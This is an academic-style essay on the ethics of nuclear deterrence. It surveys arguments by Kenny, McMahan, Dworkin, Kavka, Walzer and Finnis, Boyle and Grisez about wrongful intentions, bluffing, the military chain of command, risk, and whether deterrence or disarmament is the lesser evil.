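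Kenny thought that a bishop, B. C. Butler, had given a decisive answer to anyone who defends such intentions. Butler argued that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise, so a government certain of success would have no intention to retaliate. But no government can be certain, so every real deterrent includes the intention. Kavka replied that his own argument needs only a high enough chance of success. Butler shows that people who intend to retaliate accept some chance of a massacre. An absolutist will say that they may not resolve to carry out a massacre, however small the chance of it happening, while Kavka's assumption about high stakes allows them to. The two sides therefore disagree more about that assumption than about the logic of deterrence.

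### Plans that need people to be in danger

In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) tried to explain why an intention should matter when the danger to civilians would be the same without it. He compared six policies, two of which would have needed technology that did not exist.

| Policy | What the government does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Intends to retaliate if attacked, and makes this known | Wrong |
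| Bluff | Threatens to retaliate but has secretly decided not to | Permissible |
| Retaliation machine | Installs a device that fires automatically after an attack | Wrong |
| Mere possession | Keeps the weapons and makes clear that it has no definite plans for them | Doubtful, because retaliation remains open |
| Autoretaliator | Deflects half of the incoming missiles onto enemy cities that it has chosen in advance | Wrong |
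| Bounce back | Returns half of the incoming missiles to wherever the enemy fired them from | Permissible |

If the enemy keeps its missiles near its cities, the autoretaliator and the bounce-back device may put the same number of civilians in the same danger. But suppose the enemy moves its people out of the cities. The government with the autoretaliator would have to aim at wherever they went, because its plan works by putting them at risk. The government with the bounce-back device would not need to do this, and if the enemy moved its missiles to a desert, the device would return the missiles there.

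A similar test separated a deterrent that benefits from the fear of collateral deaths from one that planners build around those deaths. By this test, an ordinary countercity deterrent is wrong even if everyone who runs it hopes no civilian will die. Dworkin locates the wrong in the plan, which requires the government to keep innocent people in danger and to restore the danger whenever it fades, so the bad intention is much more than a private state of mind.

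Dworkin accepts that, surprisingly, his view would permit using a device that bounced the missiles onto Switzerland, since the Swiss are no less responsible for the attack than the enemy's civilians are. Many people will think that proportionality, or the special complaint of neutral bystanders, rules this out even if nobody intends to harm the Swiss.

Kavka replied that both devices may be permissible. A government's willingness to aim at civilians may reveal worse values, but it does not follow that the government acts wrongly when the danger is small and the benefits are large. He compared the government's act to throwing a stick of dynamite out of a window just before it explodes, even though it might injure someone in the street. That seems permissible, especially if one's family is in the room. But the dynamite case resembles the bounce-back device, because the thrower would be just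 as safe if the street were empty, whereas a countercity deterrent works only if there are civilians to threaten.

Dworkin also asks whether a government could justify its threat to the people whom the threat endangers. It could justify the threat to an aggressor, who can avoid the harm by not attacking. He compares this to a policy of making drunk drivers pay into a fund for people injured in road accidents. The drivers know about the policy and can avoid paying by staying sober, so they have no complaint even if they did not cause those particular accidents. The government could not justify its threat to a Soviet child in this way, because the child could do nothing to prevent a Soviet attack.

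The government might tell the child's parents that nuclear deterrence also protects them from a conventional war. Dworkin knew of no evidence that they gained more than they risked, and he thought that a government could not impose such a bargain on people who had no control over it. Kavka considered this too strict, because societies quarantine people with contagious diseases without having to show that quarantine benefits them. The comparison is imperfect, since the person in quarantine is a danger to others and the child is not.

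### Bluffing, not deciding and merely possessing

Someone can accept everything Kenny says about wrongful intentions and still deny that deterrence requires such an intention. Kenny took this possibility seriously. A deterrent is meant to give an enemy a reason not to attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the deterrent has failed, and a retaliatory strike cannot change that.

A leader might bluff by threatening to retaliate while secretly resolving never to do so. Ramsey suggested something similar but later withdrew the suggestion. McMahan points out that the possibility of a bluff does not excuse any actual government, and he saw no sign that Reagan was bluffing. Candidates in a democracy could not campaign on a promise to bluff without revealing the bluff, so voters who support a deterrent are authorizing their leaders to mean the threat.

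A leader might instead put off deciding whether to retaliate until an attack comes. Kenny agreed that this could be enough to deter, since the people at the top need only refuse to rule retaliation out. But he argued that being willing to retaliate is as wrong as intending to do so, because an absolutely wrong act is by definition never permissible, and a leader who keeps it as an option treats it as permissible.

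Kenny liked to ask defenders of deterrence what they thought they should do if it failed. If a friend said that the only thing to do then was surrender, Kenny felt they agreed on the main moral point and could go on to discuss risks and costs. If the friend said that he would have to carry out the threat, Kenny could only tell him that he was "a man with murder in his heart".

His argument works against a leader who has deliberately kept massacre among her choices, and is weaker against one who rejects massacre but doubts her own resolve. A man who has given up drinking may doubt that he could refuse a glass at his brother's wedding, but this does not make him willing to drink. However, a leader who has approved the target lists and trained the crews has also prepared to carry out a massacre.

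Kavka had other doubts about leaving the decision unmade. The policy might deter a cautious enemy but fail against a reckless one, and a government might not notice in time that its enemy had become reckless, as the democracies were slow to recognize the threat from Hitler. He also thought that a nation could have an intention that its leaders lacked. He suggested that a group intends to do something if it has the means, has plans for using them, and would probably carry out those plans if the occasion arose.

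Kavka imagines a country in which everyone secretly opposes retaliation but believes that everyone else supports it. None of them intends to take part. After an attack, however, enough of them would do what they thought their comrades expected to launch the missiles. It seems right to say that this country intends to retaliate. Likewise, a president who has not decided whether to retaliate may command forces that would almost certainly fire.

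Others rely on possession alone. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, coined the term *existential deterrence* for the fear that weapons cause simply by existing. In a passage that Kenny quotes, Bundy wrote that this kind of deterrence "rests on uncertainty about what could happen", not on strategic theories or announced policies. It is strong as long as each side has many weapons that could survive a first strike.

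Kenny thought this was largely correct. An enemy holds back because it cannot tell whether the other side would be mad enough to retaliate, and the other side cannot tell either. A president does not know what his successors would do, or even what he himself would do in a real crisis. Kenny then asked whether merely possessing a power could be immoral. He based his answer on what a nation must require of its servicemen to have that power.

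### The people who would have to fire

Missiles give a nation the power to destroy its enemy only if someone would launch them. Kenny argued that everyone in the chain of command must therefore be prepared to give or carry out an order to kill millions of noncombatants. Every serviceman he had spoken to hoped deeply that the order would never come, but the policy of deterrence still required them to be ready for it. Kenny was not a pacifist. He was horrified by the policy because he considered the military profession honourable, and the policy made readiness for mass murder a mark of a good serviceman.

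McMahan agrees about the facts. If people at every level were bluffing or undecided, an enemy would soon find out. The armed forces must therefore select people partly for their willingness to fire on command, and train them to do so. The crews must intend to retaliate even if the president does not.

Dworkin denies this. He says that the crews intend only to obey their superiors, giving up some of their independence as all military service requires. But a man who knows that his missile points at a city knows that obeying an order to fire would mean a massacre. He cannot exclude the massacre from his intention by calling it obedience, any more than Anscombe's bomber could by making a speech to himself. By Kenny's rule about conditions, his readiness would be innocent only if the order made the massacre right. Dworkin's reply better fits a sailor who does not know the target or who would refuse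 an order to fire at a city.

The crews' readiness also matters in practice, because under nuclear attack people would have so little time that they would mostly do what they had planned and trained to do. Kenny recalled that the British war cabinet of the Second World War had time to argue and change its mind, and its decisions differed greatly from anything its members would have planned in peacetime. An American president would have only thirty minutes to identify an attack by intercontinental missiles and choose a response. A Soviet cruise missile could reach its target in Europe in about ten minutes.

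Walzer rejected, in a footnote, the idea of solving the problem by replacing the crews with a computer that launches the missiles automatically. The enemy might seem responsible for both its own attack and the retaliation, because it would know about the computer in advance and nobody on the other side would make any decision between the two. But the people who designed the program and the leaders who ordered it would be responsible for the retaliation, because they had planned it and intended it to happen under certain conditions.

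Kavka disagreed. A machine has no intentions, and he thought the person who installs it intends at most to risk starting a process that may end in a massacre. Installing it would then be wrong only if the risk was unjustified. Walzer seems to have the better argument. A man who wires a bomb to his front door is arranging for it to explode when a visitor opens the door, not merely risking that it will. The computer also prevents anyone from relenting, although, as Dworkin points out, an enemy who knows this is less likely to attack.

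### Is the ban on intending absolute?

McMahan thought most attempts to escape the Deontologist's Argument missed its real weakness. He asked whether the ban on intending a massacre is absolute, as the ban on committing one is supposed to be, and argued that either answer creates a problem for the argument.

If the ban is not absolute, a government may accept a bad intention as the lesser evil when it keeps the peace. Kenny describes defenders of deterrence who call the willingness to massacre "a slight and almost metaphysical evil" and enter it on the debit side along with the cost of the missiles. He rejects this view, but McMahan finds it cogent if the ban has exceptions and deterrence protects peace and freedom as well as its defenders believe. In that case, the argument about intentions shows only that deterrence involves an evil that its benefits may outweigh.

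If the ban is absolute, the government must give up deterrence whatever happens. McMahan argues that running a successful deterrent would then be just as wrong as fighting a nuclear war. He reasons that because the duty not to murder is stronger than the duty not to lie, murder is worse than lying, and anything that would excuse a murder would also excuse a lie, but many excuses for lying would not excuse murder. He infers that if two duties have the same excuses, breaking one is as wrong as breaking the other. Since absolute duties have no excuses, he concludes that it must be equally wrong to break any of them.

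An absolutist can reply that killing a hundred people is worse than killing one, even though both are always forbidden. McMahan grants that a nuclear war would have worse consequences than a successful deterrent and would show greater depravity in the people who started it, but he insists that the argument still treats the two as equal in their intrinsic moral character, which he finds absurd.

Dworkin denies that they are equally wrong, because two acts can both be bad enough to be impermissible without being equally bad. It is forbidden to fire a pistol at a baby whether the pistol holds five bullets or six, but someone who had to do one or the other should choose five. This seems right. If nothing could excuse an act, we must never do it, but that leaves open how wrong it is.

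McMahan finds firmer evidence in how people who use the argument behave. The American bishops condemned any intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence and doubted that planned American strikes would be proportionate, yet they did not call for unilateral nuclear disarmament. Paskins called the Western deterrent immoral but recommended deep cuts instead of immediate abolition. He compared the West to a man having an affair with a woman who might kill herself if he left her suddenly. Yet nobody would let a government gradually phase out a policy of burning cities. McMahan concludes that these writers do not really believe that deterrence is as wrong as nuclear war. They may just be inconsistent, but it is hard to see how they could allow any delay if the ban on the intention were absolute.

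### Sinceria, Incertia and the lone bluffer

In practice, a country that intends to retaliate usually runs some risk of doing so. McMahan suspected that this connection made the Deontologist's Argument seem better than it was, and he invented cases in which one is present without the other.

Two small undemocratic countries face the same nuclear-armed enemy. The leaders of Sinceria fully intend to retaliate if it attacks. The leaders of Incertia have heard the Deontologist's Argument and believe that retaliation would be wrong. They have deliberately made no decision, but they know that they might fire under the pressure of an attack. The enemy senses their hesitation and is therefore more likely to attack them. McMahan gives no probabilities, but some invented ones show how the case works:

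- Sinceria: a 1 per cent chance of attack × a 90 per cent chance of retaliating = a 0.9 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons
- Incertia: a 4 per cent chance of attack × a 40 per cent chance of retaliating = a 1.6 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons

Incertia's leaders are less than half as likely to retaliate if attacked, but they are more likely to end up using their weapons. With these figures, this holds whenever their hesitation raises the chance of an attack above 2.25 per cent. If the chance rose only to 2 per cent, Incertia would be less dangerous than Sinceria, but McMahan needs only one possible case in which it is more dangerous. In such a case, the Deontologist's Argument condemns Sinceria and not Incertia, although Incertia is more likely to commit the massacre.

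Kenny can answer that if Incertia's leaders have kept retaliation as an option, they are willing to commit a massacre, and he would condemn them too. He could not then defend their indecision as morally better. But he would still be judging both countries by their state of mind, and he could not learn from that which of them was more likely to kill millions of people.

In McMahan's other case, a head of state has sole control of her country's nuclear weapons and finds using them so abhorrent that she knows she never would. If she gives them up, an implacable enemy will probably attack with its own. If she keeps them and pretends that she would retaliate, the chance of an attack is negligible. She can hide the bluff, but only by deceiving her own armed forces. They stand ready to fire on her order but cannot fire without her, so nobody will use her weapons.

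According to the chain-of-command reply, it is wrong for a leader to keep nuclear weapons even if she has no wrongful intention of her own, because the policy depends on crews who intend to commit a massacre. McMahan thinks that she may keep the weapons and even has a duty to do so. A critic might condemn only the crews and excuse the leader because she does not share their intention. McMahan answers that voters in a democracy are in the same position when they demand a deterrent and leave it to their leaders to form the intention to use it, so this critic would have to excuse the voters as well.

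Dworkin accepts the bluff. The leader is not prepared to harm innocent people, and her lie to her subordinates shows only that lying is sometimes permissible. Ramsey's reason for withdrawing his own bluff still has some force, because she leads thousands of people to prepare to commit murder. Yet if the only way to spare them this is to let an enemy kill millions, she seems right to keep the weapons. Real leaders are seldom so sure of themselves, and if they died or lost office, other people could fire the weapons, so her case excuses few actual governments.

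### Risking wrongdoing

McMahan proposed keeping the claim that the threatened strikes would be wrong and replacing the wrongful-intentions principle. His new principle is that, other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, or to support a policy that creates a risk of such wrongdoing in one's name. Any deterrent that citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that their government will use nuclear weapons wrongly and with their authorization, so it is wrong, other things being equal, for them to support one.

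People can risk doing something on purpose, even though they can always decide against it. McMahan gives the example of a man with a violent temper who buys a gun and so risks killing someone. Kavka had similarly contrasted a driver who speeds a sick passenger to hospital, deliberately risking an accidental killing, with a mild young man who joins a violent gang and so risks one day killing somebody on purpose. A country that builds a nuclear arsenal resembles the young man, because it risks later choosing to kill.

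The new principle fits McMahan's cases better. It does not treat Incertia as innocent merely because its leaders avoided making up their minds. It permits the lone leader's bluff, since she runs no risk of using the weapons, but it does not permit her citizens to support her policy, because they do not know she is bluffing. McMahan calls this paradoxical, but people can reasonably judge a policy by the risks they have reason to believe it carries.

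The principle is still about what people do, or what others do on their behalf, and not simply about getting the best results. Walzer wrote that "we threaten evil in order not to do it". McMahan found this absurd, because a government that gave up its nuclear weapons could not use them. Deterrence might prevent other governments from using theirs, and McMahan agreed that people should also try to prevent this, but he treated it as a separate duty.

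The principle holds only other things being equal, so other considerations can outweigh it. McMahan concedes that if abandoning deterrence would probably have very much worse consequences than keeping it, people may be justified in running the risk. How wrong deterrence is then depends partly on how likely the weapons are to be used and partly on what would happen without them. Two people who agree completely about how wicked it is to destroy a city may still disagree about whether to keep the missiles if only one of them thinks a nuclear attack on a disarmed country is likely.

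## Must an effective deterrent threaten the innocent, and if so must it be given up?

In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), the Catholic scholars John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that the West had to give up its nuclear deterrent, even if it disarmed alone. They predicted that the Soviet Union would then dominate the West, whereas people who oppose deterrence on moral grounds often expect that giving it up would be fairly safe. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that no earlier contribution to the moral debate about nuclear weapons was more important than the book.

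Finnis, Boyle and Grisez's argument has the same outline as the Deontologist's Argument, and the act that nobody may do or intend is killing the innocent. They gave unusual attention to what Western governments actually planned and threatened, and they accepted the conclusion without qualification.

### Common morality

The authors appealed to what they called *common morality*, which the New York Review describes as the morality of the Torah, as Christian moral writers have passed it on. The term does not refer to whatever most people believe. Bishop (1988), in *The Crime of Deterrence*, explains that common morality includes some absolute bans, which hold whatever good an act might achieve or evil it might prevent. The authors belonged to the natural-law tradition, whose members think that people can know such rules by reason, without religious revelation.

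Common morality also requires people to defend a decent society. The authors thought that Western democracies had serious faults but could become just, whereas a Leninist state could do so only by ceasing to be Leninist. The West therefore had a duty to resist Soviet power as well as a duty not to intend to kill the innocent. In *Thou Shalt Not Do Nuclear Murder, Nor Intend To*, Hanink uses a medical comparison to show that these duties are consistent. Doctors must care for patients with kidney failure, but they may not seize kidneys from healthy people, even if nothing else would save the patients.

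Grisez (1982) argued in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* that the ban on killing rests on the fact that human life is good in itself, so anyone who chooses to kill a person closes his will to that good. He limited the rule to the innocent to set aside capital punishment and the killing of enemy soldiers, which most Jews and Christians have sometimes thought justified. Two of the three authors went further and held that every intentional killing is wrong, but their argument about deterrence does not depend on this.

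### What Western governments threatened

The authors found two threats behind Western policy. *City swapping* is the threat to destroy an enemy's cities in return for attacks on one's own, so that Moscow is held hostage for the safety of New York, Paris or London. *Final retaliation* is the threat to devastate the enemy's whole society after an all-out attack.

Final retaliation had been official American policy under the name *assured destruction*. Robert McNamara had moved partly towards counterforce in 1962, but by 1968, when he left office, he was describing deterrence as assured destruction. In a book that Grisez quotes, he defined this as the ability to absorb a surprise attack and still damage the aggressor until its society was "simply no longer viable in twentieth-century terms". McNamara's department changed its figures for the required damage over the years, but the best-known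 are a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Grisez gives a quarter of the population and half of industry, and also mentions a threat to kill 20 million people. By the 1980s, a quarter of the Soviet population was nearly 70 million.

Britain had a much smaller force, and its planners wanted to be able to destroy Moscow despite the missile defences around it, a standard they called the *Moscow criterion*. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny observed that a single British submarine could do more damage than any Soviet government was likely to accept, but only if its warheads were aimed at cities or at military targets in crowded areas. If planners judge their force by whether it can destroy a city of several million people, "attacking the city" is a true description of what they are preparing to do. By Anscombe's test, they cannot disown that description,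 even though an official could call Moscow a military target because it contained the Soviet government and military command.

The authors also relied on leaders' statements, several of which Hanink repeats. In his memoirs, Eisenhower wrote that he firmly intended to launch the Strategic Air Command, America's nuclear bomber force, on trustworthy evidence of a general attack on the West. In a 1985 interview with *Time*, Reagan imagined a president who learns that Soviet missiles are on their way and whose only option is to push the button so that the attackers die too. Reagan deplored this policy as uncivilized but did not change it.

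Other officials were more guarded. William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, assured the American Catholic bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". Within two weeks, the defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, told Congress that a nuclear exchange could destroy the political, military and economic assets that Soviet leaders valued most. The authors concluded that governments threaten to destroy more than they target. But Weinberger's statement is weaker evidence than Reagan's, because Weinberger spoke of assets, not people.

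Grisez found a clearer statement in the 1983 military posture report of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The chiefs wrote that deterrence depended on the ability and will to do the Soviet Union damage "disproportionate to any goals that rational Soviet leaders might hope to achieve". They added that retaliation should be "focused on Soviet values". Grisez explained that strategists use "values" to mean people and property as distinct from military forces. The word "disproportionate" gave him weaker evidence. The chiefs meant that Soviet leaders should lose more from an attack than they gained, so the word doesn't show whether the damage would be disproportionate in the moral sense.

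### Grisez on targeting

Grisez thought that the American deterrent would include an intention to kill millions of innocent people even if every warhead were aimed at a military target. He wrote that "targeting is not the issue", because the government's purpose is to deter and those deaths are an essential part of the harm it threatens. He therefore held that the government chooses the deaths and does not merely accept them as a side effect.

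This need not conflict with the plan test that Boyle and Finnis defended. Under that test, the deaths of people beside a missile silo are unintended if no step of the strike depends on them. Grisez was considering a larger plan, which begins in peacetime and uses the prospect of those deaths to influence the enemy. Ramsey replied that such a plan uses the enemy's fear and not the deaths themselves. That answers the objection for a government that tries to reduce civilian deaths, but not for one that has promised the enemy enormous losses and sincerely means to inflict them, which is how Grisez saw the Joint Chiefs.

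Sagan reports a private conversation in which a critic told him that his proposals would weaken deterrence by reducing collateral damage. Sagan answered that if the United States uses collateral damage to deter, the damage is no longer collateral. Grisez would have agreed. But Sagan believes that a deterrent can work without that damage, so he wants to reform American policy rather than end it, as Grisez wanted.

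James Turner Johnson, an American historian of the just-war tradition, objects in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality, and Realism/A Fighting Chance* that the authors stretch the idea of intention too far by counting what planners know about a target as part of what those planners intend. The authors see no real difference between aiming nineteen missiles at military targets in Moscow and attacking the city's population, but Johnson, like Ramsey, sees an important one.

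Johnson is right that knowing people will die is different from intending their deaths. But Grisez's argument also depends on how a government uses those deaths when it threatens them, and Johnson's objection does not address this.

Grisez added that the threat would wrong even the enemy's soldiers. Soldiers may be killed in a just battle because they are fighting, but in final retaliation they would die for the same reason as everyone else in the city, because their leaders valued their lives.

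### Can a permissible threat be frightening enough?

All this evidence is about particular governments, which could change their plans. Kenny asked more generally whether any use of nuclear weapons is "both ethically justified and sufficiently extensive to underpin the deterrent threat". He accepted that a government might rightly use a nuclear weapon to intercept a missile, destroy a submarine or make a demonstration in an uninhabited area, but nobody claimed that threatening such uses would be enough to deter an attack. Threatening to destroy cities might be enough, but destroying them would be murder. Defenders of deterrence therefore need a use between these extremes, and Kenny thought that even their best candidate, an attack on the enemy's forces, transport and command, would kill far too many people.

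Finnis, Boyle and Grisez also looked for such a threat and concluded that there was none, partly because of the number of deaths an attack would cause. They cited official estimates that a major American attack on Soviet nuclear forces, other military targets and economic targets would promptly kill 20 to 40 per cent of the Soviet population, or 55 to 110 million people. The standard for assured destruction, a quarter of the population, falls within this range. A plan that avoided aiming at people could therefore kill as many as one that aimed at them.

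Their other reason would apply even if weapons became much more accurate. Once a nuclear exchange begins, they argued, a government can deter attacks on its own population only by threatening to reply in kind. Suppose NATO has destroyed several Soviet bases and the Soviet Union threatens to burn Hamburg unless NATO stops. If NATO has truly given up attacks on cities, it can threaten to destroy more bases, which the Soviet leaders may already expect to lose. NATO seems to need to threaten Leningrad to protect Hamburg. A counterforce deterrent would then depend on a countercity threat held in reserve.

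Hanink explains that the authors also rejected missile defence as a solution, because no shield would be reliable enough and an enemy might fear that a country with one was preparing to strike first. Grisez thought that a just deterrent must be part of a capacity to fight and win a large nuclear war. He doubted that the United States could acquire that capacity, and was sure that it could not do so without an all-out arms race, which would itself need justification.

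This reasoning assumes that leaders fear most for their cities. Crisis Magazine's review of the book disputes this. Soviet leaders had killed enormous numbers of their own citizens through purges, forced collectivization and famine, while consistently protecting their own power. The reviewer inferred that threatening the forces and institutions that kept them in power might deter them more than threatening their people.

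Sagan similarly argues that present-day dictators such as Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un may not care greatly about civilian lives, but probably care about their armies, their hold on power and their own survival. He therefore proposes threatening an enemy's forces and senior leaders, with conventional weapons wherever possible. American policy already disavows the intentional targeting of civilians. Sagan adds that an enemy may not believe a threat to massacre its population, in which case the threat would make an attack more likely.

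A threat to kill leaders offers an answer to the problem of Hamburg, because it gives the people who would order the city's destruction a reason not to. But leaders live and work in capitals, sometimes in bunkers that only a large explosion could destroy. They may also fire first if they fear a strike is coming. Sagan admits this danger but prefers it to the danger that an enemy will dismiss threats against cities as bluffs. He also points out that the United States has always targeted enemy leaders.

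Neither side has much evidence about which threats work. A country that is never attacked may have deterred its enemies by threatening their cities or their leaders, or its enemies may never have wanted to attack. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez probably had the better description of the deterrent that existed in 1987, but they did not show that every effective deterrent must be like it. The answer to Kenny's question may be yes if the enemy has few weapons, and these are kept far from its cities and controlled by a ruler who values his own life.

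### Disarming whatever follows

Grisez had already reached his conclusion in a 1970 article. About twelve years later, in a lecture titled *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, he repeated that everyone who shared the murderous intention should repent and help to dismantle the deterrent immediately. In his view, nothing the Soviet Union might do afterwards could justify keeping it. In their book, the three authors likewise called for the West to renounce its deterrent at once, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

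A president who had privately resolved never to fire would still have this duty. On this view, deterrence is a *social act* that a whole society performs. Tens of thousands of people prepare the weapons and stand ready to use them, and many others give the policy their political support.

In his lecture, Grisez argued that the government would invite disaster if it kept the weapons but publicly withdrew the threat. The Soviet leaders would doubt that the new policy would last, and might attack while the United States was temporarily unready to retaliate. This is a strange argument for dismantling the weapons, since a country without any would be even less ready to retaliate. It also appeals to bad consequences, which he refused to accept as a reason for keeping the deterrent. He would have done better to rely on Kenny's argument that people would still have to be willing to fire the weapons.

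In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), Finnis, Boyle and Grisez acknowledged that Western disarmament might lead to Soviet domination. At best, they expected *Finlandization*, in which a country keeps its own government but defers to Moscow, as Finland did in its foreign policy. At worst, the West would share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. A reviewer in The New York Review thought them too pessimistic, because the Soviet economy was very weak and a state that could barely manage Poland was unlikely to want to govern France. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 supports the reviewer's view of its weakness, but nobody knows what it would have done if the West had disarmed in 1987.

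The reviewer for *Crisis* thought that they had not been pessimistic enough. He argued that American weapons also helped to restrain the Soviet Union from attacking China, and that without them a nuclear war between the two was likely. Other states might also build nuclear weapons once they could no longer rely on Western ones. In 1982 he had asked Thomas Gumbleton, a bishop who favoured unilateral disarmament, whether the point about China would change his mind, but received no answer. The reviewer was too confident that disarmament would almost certainly lead to war in Asia. But even a modest chance of such a war means that supporters of disarmament cannot assume it would at least make nuclear war less likely.

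He also argued that the authors treated disarmament as mere inaction, so that the Soviet Union alone would be at fault for any evil that followed. He compared disarmament with the appeasement of Hitler in the 1930s, for which people rightly hold British leaders partly responsible. The authors could accept that a government is answerable for the foreseen results of disarming. If Chinese civilians died, their deaths would be a serious side effect, and the government would have to do everything it rightly could to prevent them, but the authors hold that it could not rightly threaten to massacre other civilians.

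McMahan criticized people who condemn the intention but do not call for immediate disarmament. His criticism applied to the American Catholic bishops, who accepted deterrence as a temporary arrangement on the way to mutual disarmament. *Crisis* cites an account that Joseph Bernardin, who chaired the committee that drafted the bishops' letter, ruled out support for unilateral disarmament at the start. If so, the committee excluded one possible conclusion before considering the arguments for it.

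Grisez had already argued against tolerating the deterrent for a time. In traditional theology, he explained, to tolerate an evil is to permit someone else's wrongdoing without choosing it, as a government may permit what it considers false religion out of respect for religious liberty. People cannot tolerate their own wrongdoing in this sense. A nation that keeps its murderous threat while it negotiates still chooses to make that threat every day.

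McMahan's complaint therefore does not apply to Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, although they did not ask the same of everyone. They wanted elected officials to oppose bills that maintained the deterrent, and military personnel to refuse orders to maintain it. Other citizens had to withhold support from the policy and could protest by openly breaking the law and accepting the penalty. But these citizens could still pay taxes and vote for candidates who supported deterrence, partly because there might be nobody else to vote for.

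Hanink found this permission to vote unpersuasive. He suggested that citizens might show more respect for democracy by rejecting any candidate who would intend to kill the innocent on their behalf. One could defend the permission by distinguishing what voters intend from what they foresee. Someone who votes for a candidate because of her policy on schools need not intend the rest of her programme. But such a voter would still need a serious reason, and it is hard to think of one that would justify helping to elect someone who was preparing a massacre.

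### Can anyone show that deterrence is the lesser evil?

Many people accept that threatening to destroy cities is evil but still think Soviet conquest would be worse. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez replied that nobody can show this, because there is no common scale for lives and liberties that would tell us how many lives a free press is worth. Deaths can be compared by counting them, but a comparison of deterrence with disarmament also has to include a free press, fair trials, religious freedom and the wrong of being willing to massacre people.

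Grisez thought that people who claim to make this calculation have already made their choice. They decide what they want to protect and then call the other outcome the greater evil. He found support in Richard McCormick, a Jesuit who defended *proportionalism*, the theory that when values conflict it is right to choose the lesser evil. McCormick admitted that the values had no common measure but wrote that "in fear and trembling, we commensurate", and that people in a sense adopt a ranking. Grisez took this to mean that the supposed judgement came after the choice and so could not guide it.

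Arguments from consequences can support opposite policies. One person says that the West must keep its weapons because disarmament would destroy democracy. Another says that it must give them up because sooner or later an accident or a crisis will start a war that destroys democracy and nearly everything else. Grisez did not endorse the slogan "better red than dead". He thought that Soviet domination would be a frightful evil and that some people ought to be prepared to die to prevent it. He objected to doing evil, but did not claim that suffering it would be easy.

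An example from Kenny shows how much these calculations depend on the values people put into them. A defender of deterrence might suppose that nuclear war is ten times as bad as communist domination, that disarmament makes domination virtually certain, and that deterrence carries a 1 per cent risk of war. If domination counts as one unit of badness, the sum is:

- Disarmament: a 100 per cent chance of domination × 1 = 1
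- Deterrence: a 1 per cent chance of war × 10 = 0.1

Deterrence seems ten times better. But if nuclear war is a thousand times as bad as domination, the figure for deterrence rises to 10, and disarmament seems ten times better. Two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about which policy to choose. Kenny also objected that such sums treat war as something that happens to a country, like a storm, when the risk depends partly on what its own government will decide to do.

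Some philosophers tried to compare the policies without assigning a value to liberty. In *Immoral Risks*, Lackey counted only lives. He claimed that a nuclear war between two armed countries would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a nuclear attack on a country that had disarmed. On that estimate, deterrence saves lives only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack on a disarmed country. If a disarmed country faced a 15 per cent chance of attack, for example, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the risk that much.

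McMahan (1986) used a principle that requires only a ranking of the outcomes. Suppose one policy makes a very bad outcome less likely and a significantly less bad outcome more likely. That policy is better if the increase in likelihood is not significantly greater than the decrease and the policy has no other bad effects that make it worse overall. He concluded that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons and rely on a non-nuclear defence.

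McMahan's principle shows that Grisez claimed too much. A war that kills a hundred million people and leaves the survivors under martial law is worse than a conquest that kills a few thousand, and this is clear without measuring the value of liberty. But the principle doesn't settle whether to disarm if disarmament would raise the chance of conquest by 50 percentage points and reduce the chance of war by only one point. That would depend on how much worse war is than conquest, and Grisez seems right that people have no agreed scale for this.

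Even so, the lack of a common measure for comparing the evils of deterrence and disarmament does not by itself support disarmament. If it prevents anyone from showing that deterrence is the lesser evil, it also prevents anyone from showing that deterrence is the greater one. Grisez's argument removes one justification for keeping the deterrent, but the reason for giving it up is still the ban on intending to kill the innocent.

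Grisez also had to explain how just-war writers could still require proportionality if such comparisons were impossible. He proposed treating proportionality as a matter of fairness. Before leaders accept civilian deaths in an enemy country, even as a side effect, they must ask whether they would think it fair for the enemy to treat their own people the same way. This test is a useful check on a planner who finds 300,000 foreign deaths tolerable, but it does not justify a threat against cities, because Grisez thought fairness could never make it permissible to kill the innocent intentionally.

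### Supreme emergency

Walzer accepted that deterrent threats were immoral, and he did not think that adding up the results of deterrence could justify it. But he thought that a community may set aside even the ban on killing the innocent in a *supreme emergency*, when it faces an imminent and terrible danger that it cannot avert any other way. His main example was Britain early in the Second World War, when bombing German cities seemed to be its only way of striking back at Nazi Germany. He did not extend this excuse to the bombing that continued after the danger had passed.

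Walzer's argument about Britain had depended on the exceptional evil of Nazism, but he relaxed this condition for deterrence. He wrote that the argument for deterrence did not require anyone to think that Stalinism was a great evil. It required only that no nation should be at the mercy of a power willing to threaten it with nuclear weapons. In an ordinary war, an army can usually compensate for the disadvantage of obeying the rules, but Walzer thought that a country without nuclear weapons has no defence against an enemy willing to use them.

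Supreme emergency had therefore become "a permanent condition". Walzer summed up his position in the sentence that McMahan found absurd, "We threaten evil in order not to do it". He thought destroying cities would be so terrible that the threat seemed defensible in comparison. But he also thought governments had to look for ways out and even take risks to use them.

Walzer's argument is weaker because the exception it makes is permanent. People can accept a terrible exception more easily if it is rare and will soon end. Every state with a nuclear-armed enemy can invoke Walzer's exception, and he acknowledged in a footnote that each new balance of terror is justified, or not, in the same way as the first. If the United States may threaten cities for this reason, Pakistan and North Korea may be able to claim the same right. Walzer left open whether the effect of new arsenals on the stability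 of the older balance would make a moral difference.

The New York Review published a more basic objection. Walzer had written that the crews who bombed German cities did what their role required, but had killed unjustly and must bear some guilt. The reviewer thought it was "intellectual suicide" to call an act wrong and then say that one simply has to do it. He thought supreme emergency was consequentialism for extreme cases, so if consequentialism is false, the doctrine fails too.

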